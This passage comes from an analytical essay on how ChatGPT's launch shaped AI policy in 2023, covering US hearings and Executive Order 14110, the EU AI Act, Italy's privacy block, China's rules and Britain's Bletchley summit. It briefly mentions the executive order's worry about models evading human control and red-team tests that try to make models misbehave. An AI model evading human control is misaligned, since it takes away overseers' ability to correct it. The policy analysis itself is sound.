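*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the United States Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Talk of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, and ethics and regulation accounted for most of the rise. Members of Congress emphasised defence, Singapore's parliament emphasised economic innovation and workers' skills, and the European Parliament emphasised ethical governance. The Swiss discussed AI less than the others, and mostly as something to regulate.

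The four legislatures have different election dates and party systems, so a local cause is unlikely to explain a rise in all of them at once. But legislators in all four also read about the AI models and warnings that followed ChatGPT, so the comparison doesn't show which international event caused the rise.

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied what the European Parliament's documents said about AI between 2020 and 2024 and found that ChatGPT changed very little. According to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works, the Parliament consistently described AI as having great potential and as something coordinated rules can govern. This is compatible with a rise in attention, because members could talk about AI much more often while saying much the same things. They had a draft AI law in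 front of them from 2021, and the launch fits Kingdon's account of symbols that reinforce something already under way.

Politicians played little part in Sweden's newspaper debate about AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31, people from industry 15 and politicians 14. The number of pieces rose noticeably from January 2023, mostly because of articles about immediate risks such as bias and lost jobs. None of the politicians wrote about long-term dangers, and most of their pieces didn't make risk a main point.

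This collection is small, and its breakdown by author is slightly inconsistent, since Bruinsma and colleagues count 14 pieces by politicians but sort only 12 of them into risk categories. Opinion pages are also a weak guide to what a government is working on, because a minister can draft a new rule without writing to a newspaper. Swedish politicians had less reason to lead, since the European Union was already writing the law. Even so, the pattern fits the Twitter evidence, in which people with a professional stake in AI took up the subject first.

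### Investors

Share prices show reactions sooner than speeches do, and investors lose money if they misjudge. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), the economists Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang estimated how much of each listed American company's work a tool like ChatGPT could do or speed up. They assessed the tasks in each occupation and added up the results across each company's workforce. Then they compared a hypothetical portfolio of the most exposed companies with one of the least exposed.

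After the launch, the most exposed companies' daily stock returns were about 0.4 percentage points higher. Over ten trading days, that gap would add up to roughly 4%. Results varied widely within industries as well as between them, which makes sense if the technology helps some companies' workers and replaces others'.

GPT-3.5 had been on sale for months, so a repackaged version should have moved prices very little if investors had already understood what language models could do. One explanation for the price moves is that investors, like officials, hadn't been paying attention. Another is that they learned from the launch that ordinary people would use such a program in huge numbers, which they couldn't have learned from a developer API.

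The date causes a problem, though, because on the afternoon of 30 November 2022 Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, suggested that the central bank might soon slow its interest-rate rises, and technology shares jumped. Comparing companies with each other cancels out anything that lifted the whole market equally, but not a speech that helped technology companies most, since many of those are also among the most exposed to AI.

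### What a before-and-after comparison can't separate

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, signed by researchers and company executives, calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Any study that treats the whole period after November 2022 as "after ChatGPT" also counts the effects of GPT-4 and the letter.

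Later events could have affected some of these studies much more than others. Rauchfleisch and colleagues stopped collecting tweets six weeks before GPT-4's release. In the news study by Ryazanov and colleagues, more than two fifths of the later period falls after that release, so the letter may account for much of the threefold rise they found in the share of "warning" labels. They say they can't establish causes. The parliamentary speeches run to 2024, by which time the White House had issued its order and Britain had held its summit. A before-and-after total can't separate speeches about ChatGPT from speeches about those events.

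None of these studies compares AI coverage with coverage of another topic, such as robotics or gene editing. If the same news sites had also published six times as many articles about one of those topics over the same months, the launch would look much less important. The sharp rise in AI articles around the end of November is still good evidence that the launch increased coverage, because it came more than three months before the release of GPT-4 and the letter.

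Some of the later events were also consequences of the launch. Google's chief executive reportedly declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business, and competitors rushed out their own products, which produced more coverage. An estimate of ChatGPT's total effect should include these knock-on effects, but they can't be separated out in the data to test whether one launch can prompt a government to act without help from the next.

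OpenAI's staff had worked on GPT-4 all year and expected it to be the release that drew attention. Without ChatGPT, the same burst of attention might have come with GPT-4 about fifteen weeks later, so the November launch may have changed little except the timing. However, OpenAI at first offered GPT-4 only to paying subscribers and to developers on a waiting list, and strong models had been available to paying developers since 2020 without causing a similar reaction.

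## Washington in 2023: from the first hearings to the executive order

The United States government had an AI policy before ChatGPT appeared, and much of what it did in 2023 grew out of that earlier work. The launches account only for what officials would otherwise have done later or not at all.

### The agenda before ChatGPT

Schiff studied 63 federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 and recorded which events officials mentioned when they explained why AI mattered. Nearly 96% of these events were what he calls traditional events, such as technical advances, AI successes at games and military competition. Only 10 documents mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. Officials rarely mentioned biased facial recognition or the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, although 57 of the documents discussed ethics.

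Schiff coded the documents alone, and nearly all came from executive agencies, which may be slower than legislators to mention scandals. Even so, officials treated demonstrations of what AI could do as noteworthy events years before ChatGPT.

The government had also begun work on risks. In October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of principles aimed largely at software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Congress had ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, dated 1 January 2021 (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). NIST had circulated two drafts during 2022, and the framework's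 release so soon after ChatGPT was a coincidence.

Congress had shown little interest in AI. In an article that Gulf News ran in June 2023, Representative Jerry McNerney, who took over the House's AI caucus in 2018, said that about 18 or 20 of the 435 members came to a typical session. According to the article, the first hearing on AI was in 2016 and the Senate had an AI caucus from 2019. When the Romanian legislator Dragoș Tudorache, who worked on AI in the European Parliament, contacted the House caucus in 2020, he found little momentum.

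### Before GPT-4

GPT-4 came out fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, so only what Congress did in between could have been a response to ChatGPT alone. In late January 2023 Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, that urged the House to look into AI. On 8 March a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on AI. In *Communications of the ACM*, Marc Rotenberg, a former Senate lawyer who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, called it the first hearing on AI policy in that Congress.

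Participants in the March hearing mentioned ChatGPT by name. Aleksander Mądry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology testified that easy-to-use programs like ChatGPT had helped make AI popular and speed its development, according to Courthouse News' *AI experts warn against abdicating regulation to Big Tech*. Representative Nancy Mace read an opening statement, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, called the moment "a clear demarcation of before and after".

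At the hearing, Merve Hickok, a colleague of Rotenberg's, made a request that had little to do with chatbots. She asked the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, to issue guidance on the agencies' own use of AI. Congress had ordered that guidance in 2020, and the deadline had passed in 2021. In Kingdon's terms, Hickok was acting as a policy entrepreneur.

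So ChatGPT alone was enough to get a hearing, though a subcommittee hearing takes little more than a willing chair and a free room.

### GPT-4, the pause letter and the company heads

OpenAI released GPT-4 six days after the House hearing and reported that it had scored in about the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking for a six-month pause. The signatories, among them Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't quickly agree to pause.

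No major developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. The signatories also asked for smaller measures, including official tracking of very capable models and large computing clusters, and watermarks to identify AI-made content. President Biden's October order covered both subjects. That doesn't prove the letter influenced him, because AI policy specialists were already discussing these ideas, but it shows that solutions were available when AI drew policymakers' attention.

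That month, Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, showed him ChatGPT on a laptop in the Oval Office. In an interview summarised by Quartz, she recalled that Biden first asked about a court case between his own state, Delaware, and New Jersey. They then asked for an explanation that a first-grader could follow. *The Behind the Scenes Technowizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, a *Wired* profile carried by Magzter, presents the executive order as a consequence: "This all happened because ChatGPT had stunned the world." That is the journalist's claim, and Prabhakar's anecdote supports only the conclusion that Biden saw the program and was impressed. Seeing it was still the kind of personal experience Kingdon had in mind.

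On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and Biden joined briefly. Each company had released a chatbot within the previous six months. The administration announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes, which extended a programme from 2020, and said it would release a draft of the overdue guidance for agencies over the summer. It also announced a new measure, a public event at which hackers would try to break the companies' chatbots.

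### The Senate hearing of 16 May

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording in which a software clone of his voice read remarks that ChatGPT had written. His Senate Judiciary subcommittee then questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry.

Altman proposed a new agency that would license the development of models above a certain level of capability. Marcus also wanted an agency and compared it to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses, with impact assessments for high-risk ones, and pointed to the European Union's draft AI law as a model. Altman also told senators that OpenAI wasn't training a successor to GPT-4 and had no plans to start within six months, which was roughly what the pause letter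 asked.

Rotenberg thought this was one of the most productive hearings in years. He noted that senators had come prepared, that both parties raised similar worries, and that several senators blamed Congress for waiting too long to regulate social media. But he noticed that nobody raised fairness until Senator Alex Padilla asked about languages other than English. The Blueprint's older agenda, on software that screens tenants and job applicants, had nearly disappeared from the discussion. ChatGPT's launch seems to have changed which AI problem senators discussed, as well as how much they discussed AI.

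The hearing was the first of six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The first three dealt with general rules, principles and legislation, and the last three with journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She found that most of the witnesses represented the technology industry.

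### Forums and promises

By June lawmakers were crowding into briefings, and at one of them some asked basic questions, such as how AI learns and where it gets its data. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, said his office had met nearly 100 outside experts. He announced a plan for legislation on 21 June and held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg came to the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024, which recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and left the details of regulation to committees.

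The White House moved faster by asking companies for voluntary commitments. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release, protect unreleased models from theft, develop ways to mark AI-generated content and publish what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies signed in September, but the administration couldn't directly enforce the commitments.

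The companies' commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, and the text names GPT-4 as an example of a released model. Officials and companies were thus using GPT-4 as the pause letter's signatories had, to mark the level of capability above which models raised concern.

### What the executive order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, justifying it by "the rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). The statement of purpose is the best official source on the order's motives, but it names no product, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT prompted the order.

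The order's most novel part concerned what it calls dual-use foundation models. These are general AI models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, by automating cyberattacks or by evading human control. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company building such a model, or planning to. The companies had to tell the government:

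- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they guarded them
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could work out something better. A company had to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications and additions. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

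Owners of large computing clusters had to report them too, if the machines sat in one data centre, had fast connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at full theoretical speed, would reach the training limit in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs use only part of that speed, so a month or more is a better estimate. In 2023 a company would have needed roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips to build such a cluster.

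OpenAI has never published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the executive order's reporting threshold. By that estimate, the threshold missed both ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the reporting duty applied only to larger models that might follow. This fits the idea that people saw the launches as signs of what a stronger successor might do, whereas a threshold low enough to cover GPT-4 would have been a response to the product itself.

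The order required companies to report information to the government but not to get a licence. A company could report an alarming test result and still release the model. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence, so he didn't need a vote in Congress. President Trump could also rescind the order without a vote, and he did so on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

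### What was new and what was already under way

The order and the July commitments look less like a sudden response when compared with what existed in November 2022.

| Measure in 2023 | What existed before ChatGPT | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| NIST guidance on AI risk | A framework in draft, on Congress's orders | NIST had to add a companion for generative AI |
| Guidance for agencies' own use of AI | A duty from 2020, overdue since 2021 | The draft came out two days after the order |
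| Protection against biased automated decisions | The Blueprint of October 2022 | Biden ordered agencies to build on it |
| Checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies | An executive order of January 2021 | New reports when foreigners train large models |
| Testing before release | No general promise from the companies | New, voluntary |
| Reports on large training runs and clusters | No such duty | New, compulsory |

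The first four rows fit Kingdon's view that symbols speed up what officials are already considering. The last two are harder to explain that way. The government had started to treat computing power as a security matter when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but it had not asked American companies to account for the models they trained at home. The new measures also concern large general-purpose models, the kind of AI that ChatGPT had just made famous.

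The timing of the executive order doesn't help to separate ChatGPT's effect from GPT-4's. The order came eleven months after ChatGPT's release and seven and a half months after GPT-4's. It also came two days before Britain opened its international summit on AI safety, which gave the White House a reason to finish by then. ChatGPT probably explains why so many politicians were paying attention, while GPT-4 gave them a particular level of capability to worry about.

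### Whether the companies gained from the attention

Khanal and colleagues think that ChatGPT's launch strengthened the large technology companies, and argue that these companies now have influence in all three of Kingdon's streams. According to their poster, the companies hire leading researchers, pay for academic work and are among the largest advertisers in the media, so they affect which problems people notice. Because they own the digital infrastructure, the solutions they offer look cheap and practical to officials. They also pay lobbyists, and people move between jobs in the companies and in government.

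In their sequel, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) describe a kind of policy entrepreneur that works across every stream and stage of policy.

Members of Congress who suddenly wanted to learn about AI in 2023 often learned from the people selling it, because Congress had closed its own technology research office in the 1990s and couldn't match Silicon Valley salaries. Altman held private meetings and a dinner for lawmakers in May, where he amused them by having ChatGPT write a speech for the chamber floor. Mądry, who briefed House members in April, had taken leave to work at OpenAI by June. Schmidt said at the time, "There's no one in the government who can get it right." Sarah West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called that a convenient story for the companies.

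This may be a general drawback of attention that comes in bursts. If lawmakers' interest had grown as steadily as AI capabilities, Congress would have had years to hire its own specialists.

The lobbying figures support the same conclusion, but less strongly than they seem to. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) reports that lobbyists' activity on AI grew by 265% in three years. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate power, and a count of lobbyists measures how much companies care about a subject, not how much they influence policy. Software and related companies accounted for 30% of the AI lobbyists in 2025. The others worked for industries such as health care, media and manufacturing, which may want different rules.

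Khanal and colleagues' evidence has a similar weakness. Research funding, advertising, lobbying and the movement of staff were all growing long before November 2022. They show that the companies were powerful, but showing that ChatGPT added anything would require comparing the years before and after its launch. Some of the examples in circulation are also unreliable. DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics*, a sympathetic summary of the argument, cites Amazon's ownership of *The Washington Post*, but Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the newspaper personally. Taeihagh himself told the National University of Singapore, where he works, that states are "far from passive" and that a public backlash can still block the companies.

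What happened to the companies' requests in 2023 is a better test, and the result is mixed. Altman didn't get the licensing agency he wanted, and by October the biggest developers faced compulsory reporting, where before they had only made voluntary promises. But they had helped write those promises, and the reporting rules left them free to release what they liked. Leach argues that industry witnesses also gained less visibly, by shaping what senators thought AI was and which forms of regulation seemed realistic. That would explain why the eventual rules required so little of the companies, but so would the limits on what a president can do without Congress.

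### Why Congress held hearings and passed no general law

A committee chair can call a hearing almost alone, but passing a law takes both chambers and, for most bills, 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. In 2023 Democrats held the Senate narrowly and Republicans held the House. The House spent most of October without a speaker, after Republican rebels joined Democrats to remove Kevin McCarthy, who had arranged AI briefings for members that spring.

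Members also disagreed about what a law should do. Adam Thierer, who has testified to Congress on AI and favours light regulation, lists the main disputes in R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025): whether a federal law should override state laws, what powers a federal AI body should have, and who should be liable when someone misuses a system. Disagreements over state law and liability had already helped to defeat a general privacy law that both parties said they wanted. Thierer's preferred answers suit the industry, but the privacy precedent is relevant whether or not one agrees with him.

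AI's breadth made agreement even harder. Representative Mark Takano said it would affect "every jurisdiction of Congress". Many committees therefore had a reason to hold a hearing and could claim a say in any bill. A general law would have had to settle copyright, jobs, elections and weapons at once. The executive branch didn't have this problem, because Biden could give each agency its own task and deadline.

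Congress also had no finished bill that both parties supported when attention turned to AI. The agencies could extend the Blueprint, the NIST framework and the cloud rules, while Senate witnesses on 16 May had proposed an agency to license models, an agency modelled on the drug regulator and a law based on Europe's. *One Year After ChatGPT, Washington Still Working Out its Relationship to AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2023) reports on a November 2023 panel whose speakers still couldn't say whether Congress would side with Democrats, who wanted stronger guardrails, or with the companies, which warned that rules would help foreign competitors.

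The Congress that held these hearings ended in January 2025 without passing a general AI law. That May, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", where members talked about the burden of regulation and beating China. Altman testified again, this time calling proposals to require approval before release "disastrous".

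## Britain, the European Union, Italy and China in 2023

Congress had no AI bill ready when ChatGPT appeared. Other governments started from different positions. Italy had a regulator that could act at once under an existing privacy law. China's internet regulator had been writing rules for algorithms since 2021, and the European Union had been negotiating a general AI law for about as long. The British government had decided in the summer of 2022 to rely on existing regulators.

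### Italy: a leak and a block

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, four months after its launch and ten days after a software fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the fault could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. The Garante opened its case after press reports of the fault, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the investigation.

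The Garante's president used Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban an organisation's use of personal data. Acting alone under an urgency procedure, he ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy for the time being. He gave four grounds:

- OpenAI hadn't properly told people that it was collecting and using their data
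- it had no legal basis for training its models on that data
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people
- nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI intended the service for people over 13

None of these grounds concerned the leak, and all of them had applied since launch. OpenAI had trained its earlier models on text from the web too, so an authority that looked at GPT-3 in 2020 could have raised the second objection then. The leak gave the Garante an occasion to act on existing problems. It fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the launch does, because it was sudden and exposed identifiable people to harm. But a similar fault in an obscure program probably wouldn't have led to a national block. In its announcement, which the German legal publisher Otto Schmidt (2023) carried in English, the Garante described ChatGPT as the best known program of its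 kind.

After the order, OpenAI itself switched ChatGPT off for users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and told the authority that it wanted to cooperate. They met by video on 5 April. In the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority listed nine measures and agreed to suspend its order once OpenAI had completed the first seven, which were due by 30 April.

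The measures included a public notice explaining how OpenAI trained its models, forms for people to object to the use of their data, and a way to get false information corrected or deleted. OpenAI also had to stop claiming that its contract with users justified training on their conversations. It could instead rely on their consent or on "legitimate interest", which lets an organisation use data without consent when its reasons outweigh the person's rights.

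OpenAI chose legitimate interest. On 28 April it said it had done what the Garante asked, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again that day (Fortune, 2023). The Garante said OpenAI had also given some of the new information to people outside Europe (ANSA, 2023). But the changes were fairly modest. New users entered a date of birth, which a child could make up, and OpenAI was still researching how to correct false statements about people.

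The Garante's longer case against OpenAI led to a €15 million fine in November 2024, but Rome's civil court annulled it in March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. The Irish authority had formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, so the court held that the Garante should have handed over the case. The judge did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules (PPC Land, 2026).

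Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations in 2023, and that Europe's data protection authorities set up a joint ChatGPT task force that April. By March 2026 none of those four countries' authorities had published a final decision about the launch period. The commentary also argues that the Italian block led to practical changes that no fine achieved, and that OpenAI probably would not have made them voluntarily. The second claim may be too strong, since OpenAI had drafted an assessment of ChatGPT's privacy risks in February 2023, before the leak, although this was three months after it launched the product.

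### China: new rules on top of recent ones

OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so Chinese officials were reacting to a foreign product that few citizens could use and to the similar chatbots that Chinese companies were hurrying to build. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot on 16 March 2023. The online retailer Alibaba presented one on 11 April, the same day that the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI.

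The regulator could move quickly because it already had two sets of rules to build on. The first, in force since March 2022, covered software that recommends content, and required companies whose services could sway public opinion to register their algorithms with it. The second covered "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, sound and video made by AI, and required labels on material that might mislead the public. Officials wrote the second set largely with faked videos in mind, but it also applied to chatbots. They adopted it on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's launch.

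A Chinese chatbot would therefore have faced regulation in 2023 even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The April draft mainly added duties specific to language models. Providers would be responsible for whatever their models generated, the output would have to be true and reflect "core socialist values", and companies would have to guarantee that their training data was accurate. If a model produced forbidden content, its provider would have three months to retrain it to prevent a repeat. Language models regularly produce false statements, so no company could have fully met the requirement that output be true.

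Guarini Global, a law and technology programme at New York University, compared the draft with the final Interim Measures, which the regulator and six other agencies issued on 10 July and which took effect on 15 August. The final text is easier to comply with. It requires companies to take effective steps to improve the accuracy of their data, and it drops the three-month deadline. It also exempts models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so laboratories can develop them without meeting the content rules. The final text keeps the political restrictions on content and the registration system from 2022.

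Guarini Global calls the measures China's first binding regulation on generative AI. They were the first binding rules written specifically for it, although the deep synthesis rules already covered much of the same output. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the general public at the end of August, two weeks after the measures took effect. In China, the foreign launch thus prompted new rules before the domestic launches to the general public.

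### The European Union: what the launches added to the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal regulated AI according to its use. It would ban a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and require little of the rest. Chatbot providers would only have had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because a customer could use GPT-3 to write poems or to rank job applicants, and OpenAI might not know which.

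The bill then went to the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, and to the European Parliament. Each adopted its own version before the two negotiated a common text.

| Version | What it required of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No specific rules |
| Council, December 2022 | Systems that customers might put to high-risk uses would have to meet high-risk requirements, in a form that the Commission would work out later. Developers could avoid this by ruling out all such uses in their instructions. |
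| Parliament, June 2023 | Developers of "foundation models" would have to assess and reduce risks, check their training data, document the model and register it. For models that generate content, they would also have to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. |
| Agreement, December 2023 | All developers would have to document their models, respect copyright and summarise their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The most powerful models would also need safety testing, incident reports and protection against theft. |

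The Council's version records thinking from before ChatGPT. Ministers adopted it on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch, but the member states' ambassadors had agreed the text on 18 November. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI, say that the Parliament added references to general-purpose systems in June 2023. But the Council's text already had a section on them, and France had proposed one in the spring of 2022. Specialists had therefore noticed the problem when only developers were using these models.

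The launches changed how EU legislators wanted to regulate general-purpose AI. Under the Council's version of the AI Act, a company could avoid most of the requirements by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, and the detailed rules could have come up to 18 months after the law took effect. Six months later, the Parliament wanted duties to apply to the model itself, however customers used it.

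The timing and accounts from the period suggest that ChatGPT and GPT-4 caused much of that change. An April 2023 news report, reposted by the Canadian privacy group FIPA, describes EU negotiators as "scrambling to update" the draft. That month, twelve members of the European Parliament who worked on the bill published an open letter responding to the call for a pause. They promised rules for very powerful AI and asked for an international summit.

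The December agreement also imposed its strictest duties on models that posed a "systemic risk", which negotiators presumed of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. Ritchie and colleagues note that only a handful of models passed this threshold at the time. It was a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order, so by Epoch's estimate it covered GPT-4, already on sale, which the American threshold had missed. GPT-3 had used about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the EU threshold.

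It is harder to show that the launches sped up the law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a start-up, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that hoped to compete with OpenAI. ChatGPT had made governments want to regulate such models and to have some of their own. The dispute nearly made the talks fail, and negotiators settled it only in a final session that lasted three days. The Parliament's elections in June 2024 explain the hurry to finish at least as well as any product launch does.

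### Britain: from light touch to summit

In July 2022 the British government published a plan to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology. Existing regulators would apply common principles, preferably through guidance, and concentrate on real rather than hypothetical risks. The white paper of 29 March 2023 kept this approach, although it came out four months after ChatGPT and two weeks after GPT-4. Ministers wrote that foundation models needed careful attention but that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action".

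The white paper shows that ChatGPT alone hadn't changed the policy by the end of March. White papers take months to write, though, so the text can't show exactly what ministers thought that week. The government's next step was still mostly about growth. In April it promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the one that had bought COVID-19 vaccines, to give Britain its own AI capabilities and encourage the use of safe models.

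The change came over the next two months. Members of both houses of Parliament attacked the white paper, and the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the pause letter when he argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born AI pioneer, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. In May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed the risk of human extinction with him and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. On 30 May all three company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

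Sunak announced the summit in June. He also turned the taskforce towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. Within the previous three months, Hogarth had signed the pause letter, asking governments to stop the largest training runs, which the taskforce would now study.

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, studied how the British government presented AI in this period and found that it changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and a description of AI as a threat to humanity. She traces the alarm to the public release of well-known generative models in late 2022 and early 2023. The dates fit, but they also suggest that the launches alone were not enough to cause the change. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both already public when ministers called new rules premature, and the change followed weeks of warnings to ministers about what the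 products meant, some of them from people who ran the companies that made the products.

Sunak's government also wanted a summit because it was looking for economic growth and an international role outside the EU. The idea predated the alarm. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had proposed holding a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019, so in Kingdon's terms the solution had already existed for five years.

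Officials cited the general speed of AI development rather than any one product. The junior technology minister Paul Scully (2023) told Parliament a week after the summit, in *Thursday 9th November 2023*, of the "unprecedented speed" of AI development, which he attributed partly to greater computing power and new model designs. Sunak gave a more specific reason in a speech on 26 October, saying that only the developers were testing the most advanced models and that "we should not rely on them marking their own homework".

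### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed the declaration, as did the EU. Some Conservatives had opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean much less. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls Bletchley the first high-level international political process to focus on advanced AI and its safety.

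In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries defined "frontier" AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, along with some specialised systems that could do similar harm. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and attributed part of the danger to poor understanding of the models' capabilities. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies in response and meet again in 2024, but they accepted no specific obligations and did not name any product.

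The summit also had results that lasted longer than a statement. Governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models, and an international panel of experts began regular reports on the science of AI safety. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, with £100 million in funding. The institute was set up to test advanced models and so "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". If it works, officials will learn what a model can do from their own tests before its public release, so they will no longer depend on a launch to get their attention.

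Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but the institute moved as fast as a start-up. The institute tests Anthropic's models by invitation, so he has reasons to be polite about it. It had no legal power to demand access or stop a release. Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" for announcing national security risks without binding rules.

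Britain's approach to regulation changed much less than its institutions did. Sunak asked how the government could write laws for something it didn't yet understand. In February 2024 his ministers accepted that all countries would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable models, but they proposed none. Labour promised such rules before it won the election that July, but a year later it still hadn't introduced a bill, as Ritchie and colleagues note. They favour a regulator for the most advanced AI, so they have a reason to call the lack of a bill a gap.

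By late 2025 Sunak was telling a journalist that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies were volunteering their models for testing (Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). In March 2026 the AI minister said that the testing body didn't need legal powers and that the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong (Hersey (2026), in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*). His position assumes that a clear trigger will come and that a usable law will be ready when it does.

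### How much the starting point explains

Italy already had a law, China a set of rules and the EU a bill, and the launches affected how officials used or rewrote them. Britain had nothing that applied to the models themselves, and ministers created a taskforce, a summit and an institute. The United States was somewhere in between, since Biden could extend existing programmes but had to stretch a wartime production law to reach the developers.

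Legal power only partly explains the different responses. Britain kept almost the same privacy law after leaving the EU, so its data protection regulator could have tried what the Garante did, but in April 2023 it published a list of questions for AI developers instead. More than twenty other EU countries had the same law as Italy, and none of them blocked ChatGPT. Existing powers made a fast response possible, but someone still had to decide to use them, and in Italy the president of a small authority could do so on his own.

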